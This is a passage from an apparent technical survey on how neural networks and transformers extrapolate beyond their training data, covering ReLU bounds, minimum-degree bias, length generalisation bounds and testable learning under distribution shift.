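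A theorem in *Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning* (Hong and Kratsios, 2024) generalises this point. If the slope of the target never exceeds L, there is a ReLU network whose error outside the unit cube is at most L times the distance from the cube, plus an approximation error that can be made as small as desired by using a larger network. If L is 1, the error at a distance of 0.01 is at most slightly more than 0.01. The theorem guarantees only that such a network exists, and training may not find it.

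Hong and Kratsios also show that a ReLU network with one input coordinate can fit any finite set of examples with distinct inputs and stay constant outside their range. In the seven-point network for x², adding −5·ReLU(x − 3) makes the output constant to the right of x = 3, so at x = 6 it is 9 instead of 24. Both networks fit all seven examples, so the limits of ReLU networks do not by themselves determine what a particular network predicts beyond its data.

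The claim is more convincing for predictions far from the data. With more examples and more hidden units, the error for x² at x = 6 approaches 9 rather than zero. Small errors can also grow when the output of one module is the input of the next. If each module adds an error of 0.0001 and can double the errors it receives, the total after 20 modules can exceed 100. Modules that compute their part of the rule exactly add no error.

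Rocha and colleagues state what would count against their view, such as error outside the data that keeps falling as data are added, even when the network cannot represent the rule. The theorem on holomorphic functions in the previous section may be such a result, since it assumes that the rule is very smooth, not that a network can represent it exactly.

### Rules that agree on the data

Infinitely many functions fit any finite set of examples and differ elsewhere. With noisy labels, even many examples may not be enough to choose between two candidates. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, turn this into a bound. Let ε be the root-mean-square difference between two rules over the training range, and let the labels have normal noise with standard deviation σ. For any method of choosing between the rules from n examples, there is at least one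 of the two for which the probability of a correct choice is at most

Φ(ε√n/(2σ))

where Φ is again the standard normal probability.

They apply the idea to the sine and its degree-9 Taylor polynomial, x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880. Between −π and π, the two curves are never more than 0.007 apart, and ε is about 0.00145. At 3π, the sine is 0 but the polynomial is about 796. With noise of σ = 0.1, 1,000 examples between −π and π give a bound of only 59%, and raising it to 95% takes at least 51,000 examples.

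More examples from the same range can eventually rule out any particular alternative to the sine, but another function always matches the sine more closely there. Telling the sine apart from its degree-13 Taylor polynomial with 95% probability would take about 7.5 billion such examples, even though the polynomial reaches about 234 at 3π. A single example from outside the range can be far more useful. At x = 4.7, the sine and the degree-9 polynomial differ by 0.54, so one noisy label is enough to choose between them correctly with 99.7% probability.

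Aguilar and colleagues also trained networks with five hidden layers on inputs between −π and π with noise-free labels, and tested them between π and 3π. The errors below are average absolute errors, as a percentage of the average size of the true function.

| Input to the network | Training labels | Error inside | Error outside if the sine is true | Error outside if the polynomial is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
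| x | Sine | 0.3% | 155.9% | 100.6% |
| x | Polynomial | 0.6% | 154.3% | 100.5% |
| sin x and cos x | Sine | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99.8% |

Without noise, the examples are enough in principle to distinguish the two rules, because the curves are not identical. But the networks that received x followed neither rule outside the training range. The network that received sin x and cos x extrapolated well, but one of its inputs was already the correct answer. Its success depended on an assumption the researchers supplied, which would have failed if the polynomial had been the true rule.

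The choice of coordinates can matter just as much without a hidden layer. The functions x² and 4^(x−1) are equal at x = 1 and x = 2 and close in between, but at x = 10 they are 100 and 262,144. Taking logarithms of both input and output turns x² into a straight line, while taking the logarithm of only the output does the same for 4^(x−1). Aguilar and colleagues fitted a straight line in each of these coordinate systems to noisy examples of x² between 1 and 2. From 2 to 10, the fit using both logarithms had an error of 3.2%, and the fit using only the output logarithm had an error above 9,999%. A network with hidden layers that used both logarithms still had an error of 83.3% because it did not continue the straight line.

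Random starting weights can also determine what a network predicts beyond its data. Rowan trained ten networks with different starting weights on the same noise-free curve, and repeated this with training regions of three sizes. The networks fitted the data similarly within each region, but their predictions tended to diverge outside it, even when the region was large.

Such disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is not evidence that a prediction is right. Rocha and colleagues trained several ReLU networks on an inverse-square rule and tested them at unseen distances from the centre. The average error was 2.42, but the networks' disagreement was only 9% of that. All of them continued in nearly the same straight lines, so they made similar errors.

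Distance from the data is also an unreliable guide. In another experiment, Rocha and colleagues used the rule sin(u), where u is the sum of the squares of the two input coordinates. The training inputs had u between 1 and 4.84, and the distant test inputs had u up to 16. Because the sine repeats every 2π, 56% of these test inputs have the same labels as values of u inside the training range, but they were on average farther from the training examples than the other 44%.

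A search over formulas found the exact rule from the training examples and predicted the labels of those 56% with only rounding error. An ensemble of six neural networks had an error of 4.43 on the same inputs, although the sine never exceeds 1. The search succeeded because the sine was among its building blocks. Without the sine, the best formulas fitted the training data much worse, and several fitted it almost equally well.

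### Certainty and constants in deeper networks

Matthias Hein, Maksym Andriushchenko and Julian Bitterwolf showed in 2019 that ReLU classifiers, including those with several hidden layers, can become arbitrarily confident as inputs move far from the training data. Such a classifier computes a score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If there are two classes and their scores differ by g, the class with the higher score gets the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ).

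Far enough along any direction, each score changes linearly with distance, so the gap between the two scores usually grows in proportion to the distance. If the gap is half the distance, the predicted class has a probability of 73% at a distance of 2 and 99.995% at a distance of 20. The probability rises whether or not the predicted class is correct, and even if the input belongs to neither class.

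Katie Kang and colleagues found that as high-dimensional inputs became less familiar, neural networks' outputs tended towards a constant close to the best prediction that ignores the input. Rocha and colleagues discuss this as a counterexample to unlimited growth. Kang and colleagues found the pattern in eight data sets with shifted inputs, in both convolutional networks and transformers and with several loss functions.

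Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the limited range of softmax outputs and partly to normalisation layers. The limited range cannot be the whole explanation, because a probability can approach 100% and still be within that range. Normalisation is more plausible, because if a layer rescales each input's activations to a fixed size, larger inputs no longer produce the ever larger scores that Hein's result depends on. The straight-line argument is also about ordinary inputs multiplied by ever larger numbers, and the unfamiliar inputs in Kang's data sets were not of that kind.

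Drifting towards a constant is more helpful in classification than in regression. For a classifier trained on ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction is 10% for each, which correctly shows that the network has no basis for choosing. For x² with training inputs spread evenly between −3 and 3, the best constant is 3. At x = 6, that constant is off by 33, while the line 6x − 9 is off by 9. Rocha and colleagues consider such a constant more dangerous in some respects than a line that keeps rising, because people are less likely to suspect a value in the middle of the usual range.

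## What does a network do with combinations and lengths it was never shown?

A number is outside the range of the training data when it is too large or too small. When inputs are made of separate symbols, such as votes, digits or letters, the training set may instead lack some combination of symbols or contain only short sequences. These gaps cover a whole kind of input, unlike the random gaps in the modular addition tables.

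### A majority vote with two rows missing

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, studied networks whose d input coordinates are all +1 or −1. They trained on every input in one part of the domain and tested on the rest, a setting they call generalisation on the unseen. The network already has every example from the seen part, so collecting more cannot help. Its predictions on the unseen part depend on the implicit bias of training.

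Take three voters whose votes x₁, x₂ and x₃ are +1 for yes and −1 for no. The majority is

maj = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2

The formula is a weighted sum of monomials, which are products of different coordinates. Squares never appear because x² = 1 when x is ±1. Every function of d such coordinates can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of the 2^d monomials. The function's degree is the number of coordinates in the largest monomial in its sum, so the majority has degree 3.

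Suppose voters 1 and 2 never both vote no in the training data. Then (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) is zero in every example, and a network can add multiples of it without spoiling the fit. The functions that fit all six seen rows are exactly

maj + a(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) + b·x₃(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)

for any numbers a and b. The coefficient of x₁x₂x₃ in this sum is b − ½, so b = ½ removes the only term of degree 3. The coefficient of x₁x₂ is a, so a = 0 then makes the terms of degree 2 as small as possible. The result is

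(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2

This is the minimum-degree solution. In general, one finds it by minimising the sum of the squared coefficients of all monomials of the highest degree, then doing the same for the next degree down, and so on. This procedure gives exactly one function.

The function is right on all six seen rows. When voters 1 and 2 both vote no, it reduces to 2x₃ − 1, so its sign matches the third vote. On the unseen row (−1, −1, +1) it gives +1, although the majority is −1. On (−1, −1, −1) it gives −3, which has the correct sign but should be −1.

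### Why training favours low degree

Abbe and colleagues proved that some networks learn the minimum-degree solution. Their main theorem concerns random features models, which are one-hidden-layer networks with random, fixed hidden weights. As in linear regression, gradient descent from zero ends at the exact fit with the smallest output weights. If the hidden weights have variance 1/d, a monomial of degree k makes up only about 1/d^k of the squared size of a typical hidden unit's output. To produce this monomial with a coefficient of 1, the squared output weights must sum to at least the order of d^k. With d = 1,000 coordinates, that sum is about a thousand for x₁, a million for x₁x₂ and a billion for x₁x₂x₃, so the fit with the smallest weights is the one with the lowest degree.

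The theorem holds in the limit of infinitely many hidden units and then infinitely many coordinates, for targets that depend on a fixed number of coordinates. It also requires a suitable activation function. With σ(z) = z², the network fits monomials of degree 1 and 2 about equally easily, so the bias toward degree 1 disappears. With ReLU, a weaker form of the bias remains.

Abbe and colleagues also proved the bias for two kinds of network without an activation function. In a diagonal linear network, each coordinate passes through its own chain of weights, while a two-layer linear network has an ordinary hidden layer whose units output their weighted sums unchanged. Suppose the target is 3 + 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁ is +1 in every example. The data cannot distinguish this from 5 + x₂, which has less weight on degree 1. If all weights start close to zero, the output bias has a large gradient from the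 beginning, while the gradient for the path from x₁ is tiny because it contains other small weights. The output bias therefore absorbs the whole constant, 5, before the path from x₁ has grown. At x₁ = −1, the network's output is too high by 4. (For the two-layer network, the proof also requires the output weights to start out larger than the hidden ones.)

A network with no hidden layer, as in linear regression, has no preference for a constant over a frozen coordinate. The bias and the weight on x₁ have identical gradients whenever x₁ is +1, so if both start at zero, each ends at 2.5 and the network learns 2.5 + 2.5x₁ + x₂. The preference therefore comes from the hidden layer.

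### Transformers and other networks

The evidence for transformers is experimental. Abbe and colleagues trained an encoder-only transformer, in which every position can attend to every other, on three target functions with 15 coordinates, and it came very close to the minimum-degree solution each time. One target was x₀x₁ − 1.25x₁x₂ + 1.5x₂x₀, and the training data contained only inputs with x₀x₁x₂ = 1. On these inputs x₀x₁ = x₂, x₁x₂ = x₀ and x₂x₀ = x₁, so the minimum-degree solution is x₂ − 1.25x₀ + 1.5x₁. On the unseen inputs x₀x₁ = −x₂, x₁x₂ = −x₀ and x₂x₀ = −x₁, so this solution has the wrong sign on all of them.

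The bias towards the minimum-degree solution is weaker in other networks. A network with four hidden layers and a one-hidden-layer network trained in a feature-learning regime both learned mixtures of that solution and the true function. Larger training steps and fewer irrelevant coordinates can both increase the share of the true function. For example, a transformer almost recovered the product of four coordinates, one of them frozen, when the input had only those four, but adding a few irrelevant coordinates pushed it towards the minimum-degree solution.

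Transformers with causal attention, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones, can also lose the bias toward minimum-degree solutions. Without markers for position, one such network learned 0.45x₁ + 0.55x₀x₁ for the target x₀x₁ when x₀ was fixed at +1. At x₀ = −1 this gives −0.1x₁, which has the right sign but a tenth of the right size. When x₁ was fixed instead, the same kind of network learned almost exactly x₀, the minimum-degree solution.

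Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, recently repeated some of these Boolean tests. Ordinary transformers scored 0% on the withheld inputs for the product of two coordinates. That is what the bias predicts if both coordinates are never −1 together, because the minimum-degree solution x₁ + x₂ − 1 then gives −3 where the product is +1. For the three-voter majority they scored 60% on average, with large differences between runs. (The minimum-degree solution derived above has the right sign on half of the unseen inputs.)

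Ma and colleagues then added an attention mask, a table of adjustable numbers that discourages attention between chosen positions. They designed it for each task using what they knew about which coordinates belong together, and it raised both scores to 100%. Building the same pattern into the attention mechanism's starting weights left the first score at 0% and the second between 64% and 70%. Training can erase a preference that exists only in the starting weights, but it largely preserved the mask. The correct predictions on unseen inputs depend on what the researchers already knew about the rule, as with the sine supplied as an input in the previous section.

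Training data can also constrain the answer for a withheld combination indirectly. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on Rule 150, which updates each cell in a row to the parity of itself and its two neighbours. The loss ignored cells whose neighbourhood had a withheld pattern, but in some runs the network predicted four successive steps, so a wrong value in an ignored cell could cause errors in later cells that did count. A separate classifier recovered the correct answers for withheld patterns from the network's hidden values with 94% to 100% accuracy, while methods that interpolated between the inputs scored 0%.

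### Coordinates with more than two values

The minimum-degree account depends on the coordinates having two values. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, trained a transformer on the product x₁x₂ with coordinates that could be −1, 0 or 1. In every training example, at least one of x₁ and x₂ was 1. The minimum-degree solution is again x₁ + x₂ − 1. The transformer instead settled close to

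(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²)/2

which has degree 4. Checking all nine combinations shows that this polynomial is simply the smaller of x₁ and x₂.

| Unseen input | True product | Minimum-degree solution | What the transformer learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| (−1, 0) or (0, −1) | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | −3 | −1 |

"The smaller of the two" is a simple rule with a high polynomial degree, so degree appears to be a poor measure of simplicity for this transformer. The outcome also depended on the size of the training steps. With steps a tenth as large, the coefficients had still not settled after six million updates, but a substantial x₁x₂ term suggested that the network was not converging to the minimum-degree solution either.

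Random features models also deviate from this bias. When the target was the constant 1 and x₁ was always 1, a model with squared activations, σ(z) = (1 + z)², learned about 0.62 + 0.37x₁, while one with sigmoid units learned almost exactly the constant. Pushkin and colleagues proved that the bias returns for suitable polynomial activations if the random hidden weights shrink towards zero. It also returns if the values are coded as evenly spaced points on a circle in the complex plane, of which +1 and −1 are the simplest case.

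### From missing combinations to longer inputs

Abbe and colleagues use the same bias to explain why networks often fail on longer inputs. Their example is parity, the product of all d coordinates. Treat +1 as a blank and the number m of −1s as the length of the input. The parity is then (−1)^m. If training includes only inputs with at most r coordinates equal to −1, exactly one function of degree r or less fits them all. One can find it by writing (−1)^m as (1 − 2)^m, expanding this and keeping the terms up to r:

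1 − 2m + 4·(m choose 2) − … + (−2)^r·(m choose r)

With r = 1, the minimum-degree solution is 1 − 2m. It is correct for m = 0 and m = 1, but at m = 2 it gives −3 instead of +1. Training on longer inputs makes the failures rarer but can make them larger. With 15 coordinates and r = 14, the training set includes all of the 32,768 possible inputs except the one with fifteen −1s. For that input, the minimum-degree solution gives 32,767 instead of −1.

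Real networks don't necessarily produce such extreme values. The theorem that networks find this solution covers only targets that depend on a few of many coordinates, and parity depends on all of them. When Abbe and colleagues trained a network with several hidden layers on the parity of 15 coordinates, it learned a mixture of the true parity and lower-degree monomials. With shorter training inputs, the coefficient of the true parity was smaller and those of the lower-degree monomials were larger.

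The preference for low degree can also help. Networks trained in the usual way failed to learn the parity of 30 coordinates even from 100,000 examples. They succeeded when training began with examples that had at most one −1, then included those with at most two, three and so on. Each stage adds larger monomials to a solution that already contains the smaller ones.

How a network represents position also affects how it handles longer inputs. In *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified one-layer attention model. Its output is a weighted sum of the symbols, where each weight depends only on the symbol's position and the length of the input. Suppose the task is to add up all the symbols, and the training inputs are at most 10 symbols long.

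With absolute position embeddings, the model has separate weights for every combination of position and length. The weights for length 11 and above get no training, so if they start near zero, the output for a longer input is close to zero. With relative position embeddings, the weight depends only on a symbol's distance from the end. The model learns a weight of 1 for the last ten symbols and zero for everything before them, so at length 1,000 it adds up only the last ten. A rule that needs just the last three symbols would work at any length.

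Chen and colleagues prove more generally that no method can succeed for every rule, because the training data contain no information about the added dimensions. Other researchers had observed that including a very small share of long examples helps, and Chen and colleagues attribute this to the examples providing a little of the missing information.

Even a well-chosen representation may not make extrapolation to greater lengths reliable. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, trained six-layer transformers on 30 million additions of numbers with up to 40 digits. The best of ten runs solved over 98% of additions with 100 digits. Other runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. All solved new additions of up to 40 digits perfectly, but their accuracy at greater lengths varied widely.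 Testing at the training lengths therefore could not show which runs would work at 100 digits.

### How long must training sequences be?

In 2025 Xinting Huang and colleagues proved that certain idealised transformers generalise to every length once the training sequences are long enough, but their proof does not give the required length. Izzo, Nichani and Lee derived a bound on that length in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025).

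In a one-layer transformer, the current position gives every earlier position and itself a score. Attention turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and takes the weighted average of what the positions contain. A one-hidden-layer network then processes the result. Let f and g be two such transformers, for example a trained network and the teacher that produced its labels. Izzo and colleagues prove that there is a length N, of order at most

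max{ 2^(p/γ), L²Δ⁷S⁶τ²/ε² }

with the following property. If the outputs of f and g differ by at most ε on every sequence of length up to N, they differ by at most a constant times ε on sequences of any length.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Number of bits of precision, so that values below 2⁻ᵖ count as zero |
| γ | Smallest nonzero gap between two scores that the same position can give |
| L | Combined size of the weights of f and g |
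| Δ | Period after which the position embeddings repeat |
| S | Number of different symbols |
| τ | Distance beyond which a symbol's score no longer depends on how far back it is |
| ε | Largest difference between f and g on the training lengths |

Once the sequence length N reaches 2^(p/γ), attention in the idealised transformer becomes a plain average over the symbols with the highest score. The transformer multiplies each score by the logarithm of N before exponentiating it, so a symbol whose score is γ below the highest gets N^(−γ) times the weight of a top-scoring symbol. At these lengths that factor is at most 2⁻ᵖ, which rounds to zero with p bits of precision. With 16 bits, this happens at a length of 65,536 for a gap of 1 and about 4.3 billion for a gap of 0.5.

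The rounding matters. In a sequence of a trillion symbols with a gap of 0.5, each lower-scoring symbol has only a millionth of the top symbol's weight, but without rounding, nearly a trillion of them could together outweigh a single top symbol by a factor of almost a million.

Once attention is a plain average, a short sequence can stand in for a long one. One of the tasks that Izzo and colleagues tested counts the zeros (c₀) and ones (c₁) in a sequence, ignores a third symbol and outputs

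sin(ω(c₀ − c₁)/(c₀ + c₁))

for some fixed number ω. A sequence with 600,000 zeros and 400,000 ones gives exactly the same output as one with three zeros and two ones. Other proportions may need a longer substitute, but m symbols are always enough to match the fraction in the formula to within 1/m, and therefore the output to within ω/m. With ω = 10, a thousand symbols match it to within 0.01. If f and g both depend on the sequence only in this way and agree on all sequences of up to a thousand symbols, they must nearly agree on a sequence of a million.

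The general bound is much larger. For L = 10, three symbols, Δ = τ = 1 and ε = 0.01, L²Δ⁷S⁶τ²/ε² is about 730 million, ignoring constants. One reason is that the trained network may attend to different symbols from the teacher, so the short sequence has to preserve two sets of proportions at once.

Izzo and colleagues tested the bound by training one-layer transformers on this task and on one that averages the symbols at every Δth position. The error levelled off as the test sequences grew longer. Longer training sequences lowered this plateau, while a larger ω or Δ raised it. These results agree with the direction of each effect in the formula, but they do not confirm its exponents, such as the seventh power of Δ. When Δ was 5, the trained attention was almost uniform over the right positions and close to zero elsewhere, as the argument about all-or-nothing attention assumes.

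The theorem also requires agreement on every sequence up to length N, and three symbols can form about 3.5 billion sequences of length 20. A second theorem requires only a small average error. It assumes that the symbols in each sequence are drawn independently, with probabilities that vary at random from one sequence to the next. Some assumption linking short and long sequences is necessary, because a symbol that appears only in long ones could otherwise have any effect. If all sets of probabilities are equally likely, the required length grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, apart from the limit set by 2^(p/γ), and the average error on long sequences is of order √ε. An average training error of 0.01 therefore guarantees only an average error of order 0.1 on long sequences.

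With two layers, the second layer receives mixtures of symbols from the first, so counting symbols is no longer enough. Izzo and colleagues build the short sequence from randomly chosen blocks of the long one, so it also preserves which symbols are adjacent. The resulting bound grows exponentially with the size of the first layer's weights. One test task is to find every earlier occurrence of the last k symbols and output how often each symbol came next. For this task, a heuristic calculation gives a sufficient length of 1/ε raised to a power of order k². In experiments with two-layer transformers, the error on long sequences again levelled off, at a higher value for larger k and for larger alphabets.

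### When nobody can compute the length

In March 2026, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no computable bound of this kind exists for general transformers with two or more layers. Their result covers transformers that round numbers everywhere except inside attention. These transformers can do the same things as programs in C-RASP, a small language whose programs count symbols and compare the counts.

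The proof turns equations into such programs. For x·y = z, the program accepts a sequence if its blocks are arranged correctly and the number of z's equals the number of x's times the number of y's. For example, it accepts three x's, two y's and six z's in the right order, together with some marker symbols. Such checks can be combined to write, for any polynomial equation, a program that accepts exactly the sequences encoding a whole-number solution. If the equation has no solution, the program rejects every sequence, just like a network that always answers no.

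No algorithm can calculate, from the size of two programs, a length by which any difference between them must appear. If one could, it would be possible to decide whether any polynomial equation has a whole-number solution by trying all sequences up to that length, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide this for all such equations. The required training length must therefore grow faster than any computable function of the program's size. This rules out a general guarantee, but particular two-layer transformers may still generalise from short sequences.

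The bounds of Izzo and colleagues are consistent with this, because a small change in the internal values of their two-layer transformers causes only a limited change in the output, whereas simulating exact comparisons of counts appears to need sharp jumps. Other researchers had already found a computable bound for one-layer C-RASP programs that grows only polynomially with the constants in the program.

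Rounding inside attention as well makes a bound possible again for any number of layers. Yang and colleagues prove that the required length is then at most exponential in the transformer's precision, width and depth, and that some transformers do require exponential length. For example, a one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can test whether a sequence contains at least 2^p copies of the letter a. It outputs "no" for every shorter sequence, so with 32 bits, only sequences of at least about 4.3 billion symbols can distinguish it from a network that always outputs "no".

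### A few long strings or many short ones

These bounds on length assume that the learner has all the short sequences it needs. In practice, the number of sequences is also limited, and adding more does not make up for sequences that are too short. Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which models with up to three billion weights, trained on 15-digit additions, failed to add 20-digit numbers. Models trained on 30-digit additions could add 60-digit numbers. Beyond a certain amount of data, more examples made little difference.

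Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, combined the two quantities in October 2026. They consider transformers that round every number, including inside attention, and have no position embeddings. A student that fits n random strings of length up to K disagrees with its teacher on longer strings with probability at most

error ≤ [s/(s − 1)] · B/(n · a(K))

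except with a small probability of failure. Here s is the number of different symbols, and B depends on the sizes of student and teacher and on the accepted risk of failure. The quantity a(K) is the probability that K random draws, each successful with probability 1/s, produce at least C successes. C is a threshold length that also depends on the two networks.

The bound a(K) comes from considering a machine that reads a string and tracks whether student and teacher have disagreed so far. Because of the rounding, this machine needs only finitely many states, and it can never return to a state it has left. For instance, a transformer of this kind can register that a letter has occurred but cannot later undo that. In any state the machine can still leave, at least one of the s symbols moves it on, so a random symbol does so with probability at least 1/s. After at most C such moves, the machine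 is in a final state, and further symbols cannot change whether the networks have disagreed. Strings that reach a final state are therefore informative about all longer strings, and a(K) is a lower bound on their share among strings of length K.

For two symbols and C = 20, the formula gives these values, where one unit is the number of strings needed if all of them are informative.

| Length K | Informative strings, at least | Strings needed (units) | Symbols needed in total (units × K) |
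|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0001% | 1,050,000 | 21,000,000 |
| 25 | 0.2% | 490 | 12,300 |
| 30 | 4.9% | 20 | 608 |
| 40 | 56% | 1.8 | 71 |
| 50 | 94% | 1.06 | 53 |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 1.00 | 100 |

Below length 20 there is no guarantee for any number of strings. Just above 20, five more symbols per string reduce the number of strings needed by a factor of about 2,000. Beyond a length of about 50, extra length mostly wastes symbols. Henry and colleagues also prove that for some tasks the error is of order B/(n · a(K)), for a suitable B, so the trade-off does not come only from a loose proof.

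Their experiments used ordinary gradient descent on three families of tasks, and they kept only the runs that fitted all their training strings. One task is to detect whether a string contains all 15 letters of an alphabet. If the letters are equally likely, about three in a million strings of length 15 contain them all, compared with about 9% of strings of length 30 and about 78% of strings of length 60. On strings five times as long as those in training, networks trained on fewer but longer strings could match or beat networks trained on many short ones with the same total number of symbols. Tasks that require a larger teacher needed both longer strings and more of them, while the size of the student made little difference.

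The formula predicts the shape of this trade-off, but engineers cannot use it to choose a length, because C depends on how many different numbers the transformer can represent, and at ordinary precision the resulting values are far too large. Rounding inside attention also limits what the transformers can compute. They can check whether each letter has occurred, but no single transformer can take a majority vote over inputs of unlimited length.

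## Can a learner test whether its guarantee survives a change of distribution?

The bounds for longer strings specify in advance how the new inputs differ from the training inputs. In practice, this difference may be unknown, but the new inputs are often easy to collect. For instance, a hospital that buys an image classifier has plenty of its own scans but few labels for them. The classifier's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy on these scans, since confidence can increase on inputs far from the training data. Researchers have therefore asked what they can prove about a network's error from unlabelled new inputs.

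### A bound with one unobservable term

The classical answer comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Take all classifiers of some type, such as all perceptrons, and call them candidates. "Old" inputs come from the training distribution and "new" ones from the distribution met in use. For every candidate h,

error on new inputs ≤ error on old inputs + D + λ

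Held-out training examples give an estimate of the first term. D measures the distance between the two distributions as the largest change in how often two candidates disagree:

D = the maximum over candidates f and f′ of |P_new(f ≠ f′) − P_old(f ≠ f′)|

The last term, λ, is the joint error. It is the lowest sum of old error and new error that any single candidate achieves.

The proof compares h with the candidate f* that achieves this lowest sum. On new inputs, h's error rate is at most f*'s error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate is at most D higher than on old inputs, where they disagree only when at least one of them is wrong. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

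Suppose a spam filter misclassifies 2% of existing users' messages, D is 5% for a new user's messages, and some filter misclassifies 1% of the existing users' messages and 2% of the new user's. Then λ is at most 3%, and the first filter misclassifies at most 2% + 5% + 3% = 10% of the new user's messages.

Estimating D requires no labels. The learner looks for the pair of candidates whose disagreements best separate old inputs from new ones, and D is 1 minus the sum of this separator's two error rates. If it misclassifies 48% of the old messages and 47% of the new ones, D is 5%. But for perceptrons with 1,000 coordinates, reducing the theorem's correction for sampling error to 10 percentage points takes about 60 million inputs from each distribution. All known algorithms for finding the best pair also take exponential time, even for perceptrons.

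The joint error is a more basic obstacle. Suppose the inputs do not change, but every new label is the opposite of what the old rule would give. Any classifier is then wrong about each input under exactly one of the two rules, so λ is 1. If the rule had stayed the same, λ could be 0. The old labelled examples and the new unlabelled inputs are identical in both cases, so a learner cannot use them to tell whether λ is 0 or 1.

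### Accept or reject

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, avoid computing D by letting the learner, meaning the training algorithm, refuse to answer. It receives labelled old examples and unlabelled new inputs. It then either rejects or accepts and outputs a classifier. In the simplest case, one candidate labels every old and new input correctly, so λ is 0. The learner must meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

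- Soundness: if the learner accepts, its classifier has an error of at most ε on new inputs.
- Completeness: if the old and new inputs have the same distribution, the learner accepts.

Completeness rules out a learner that always rejects, which would be sound but useless. The new inputs may differ from the old ones in any way. The learner only has to check for differences that could affect its error. It doesn't need to test whether the two distributions are close in general, which can take exponentially many samples in d.

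For a perceptron without a bias and standard normal training inputs, the check is short. The learner first trains until its weight vector ŵ, of length 1, is within a small distance β of the teacher's. All weight vectors of length 1 within β of ŵ are then good candidates, and the teacher is one of them. They can disagree about an input x only if

|ŵ·x| ≤ β|x|

The learner measures the share of new inputs that fall in this disagreement region and rejects if it is above ¾ε. Outside it, ŵ gives the teacher's label, so an accepted classifier errs on at most ¾ε of the sampled new inputs. The remaining ¼ε allows for sampling error.

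Completeness determines how small β must be. A standard normal input has a length of about √d, so it falls in the region with a probability of about 0.8β√d. With 1,000 coordinates and ε = 1%, choosing β = 0.0002 makes this probability 0.5%. By the teacher-student formula, a perceptron that fits its examples needs about ten million of them to get within an angle of 0.0002 of the teacher, compared with 62,000 for an ordinary error of 1%. The certificate needs more examples because it covers all good candidates at once. Two perceptrons at an angle β disagree on a share β/π of the old inputs, while the whole region contains a share about 2.5√d times as large, or 79 times here.

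Klivans and colleagues prove that (d/ε)^1.5 old examples and d/ε + 1/ε² new inputs are enough, apart from constants and logarithms. In this case, that is about 32 million old examples and 110,000 new inputs. Their figure for old examples is higher because the proof uses a cruder estimate of the inputs' length.

The test can certify predictions on inputs far from the training sample. If the new inputs are standard normal vectors multiplied by ten, they fall in the region exactly as often as before, so the learner accepts. Accepting is correct because a perceptron without a bias labels an input only by its direction.

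### Matching moments

A bias breaks this method. Suppose the teacher's boundary lies √d, or about 32, standard deviations from the origin. Almost all training labels are then the same, so the examples contain almost no information about the boundary's direction. Good candidates point in every direction, and they disagree about so many ordinary inputs that the learner would reject even without a shift. To avoid this, the learner would need a number of training examples exponential in d.

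The learner can instead compare moments, which are averages of products of coordinates, such as x₁x₂ or x₁²x₃. If all the second-order moments of the new inputs match those of the standard normal distribution, the inputs have variance 1 in every direction. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most one in a thousand then lies beyond 32 standard deviations in the direction of the boundary, whatever that direction is, so a classifier that always gives the common label has an error of at most 0.1%.

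If the boundary is nearer, the learner has to check higher moments. When the fourth-order moments match too, at most 3/5⁴, or about 0.5%, of the new inputs lie more than five standard deviations from the mean. With 1,000 coordinates, the learner has to check about 500,000 second-order moments, but about 42 billion moments if it checks every order up to four.

If nearly all training labels agree, the full algorithm for perceptrons with a bias matches moments up to an order proportional to log(1/ε) and outputs the common label. Otherwise, it finds the boundary's direction with the Hebb rule, chooses the offset with the fewest training errors and checks the disagreement region. It runs in time d^O(log(1/ε)).

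Moment matching also works on its own for any type of classifier that low-degree polynomials can approximate closely enough from above and below. The squared difference between two polynomials of degree k is a polynomial of degree at most 2k, so its average depends only on moments up to order 2k. If these moments match, two polynomials that are close on the old inputs are also close on the new ones. This covers decision trees and intersections of several half-spaces, but for a single perceptron it takes time d^Õ(1/ε²). At ε = 10%, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the exponent is 100 instead of 2.3.

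For some types of classifier, any such test needs too many examples to be practical. If the rule is whether a point lies in an arbitrary convex region, every learner that meets both conditions needs at least 2^(0.04d) old or new examples when the number of coordinates, d, is large. With 1,000 coordinates, that is about a trillion.

### One hidden layer

Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extended the approach to networks that output numbers. They measure error as the root mean square and no longer require a perfect candidate. If the learner accepts, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

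error on new inputs ≤ opt + λ + ε

Here opt is the lowest error that any network of the chosen type achieves on old inputs, and λ is again the lowest sum of errors on old and new inputs.

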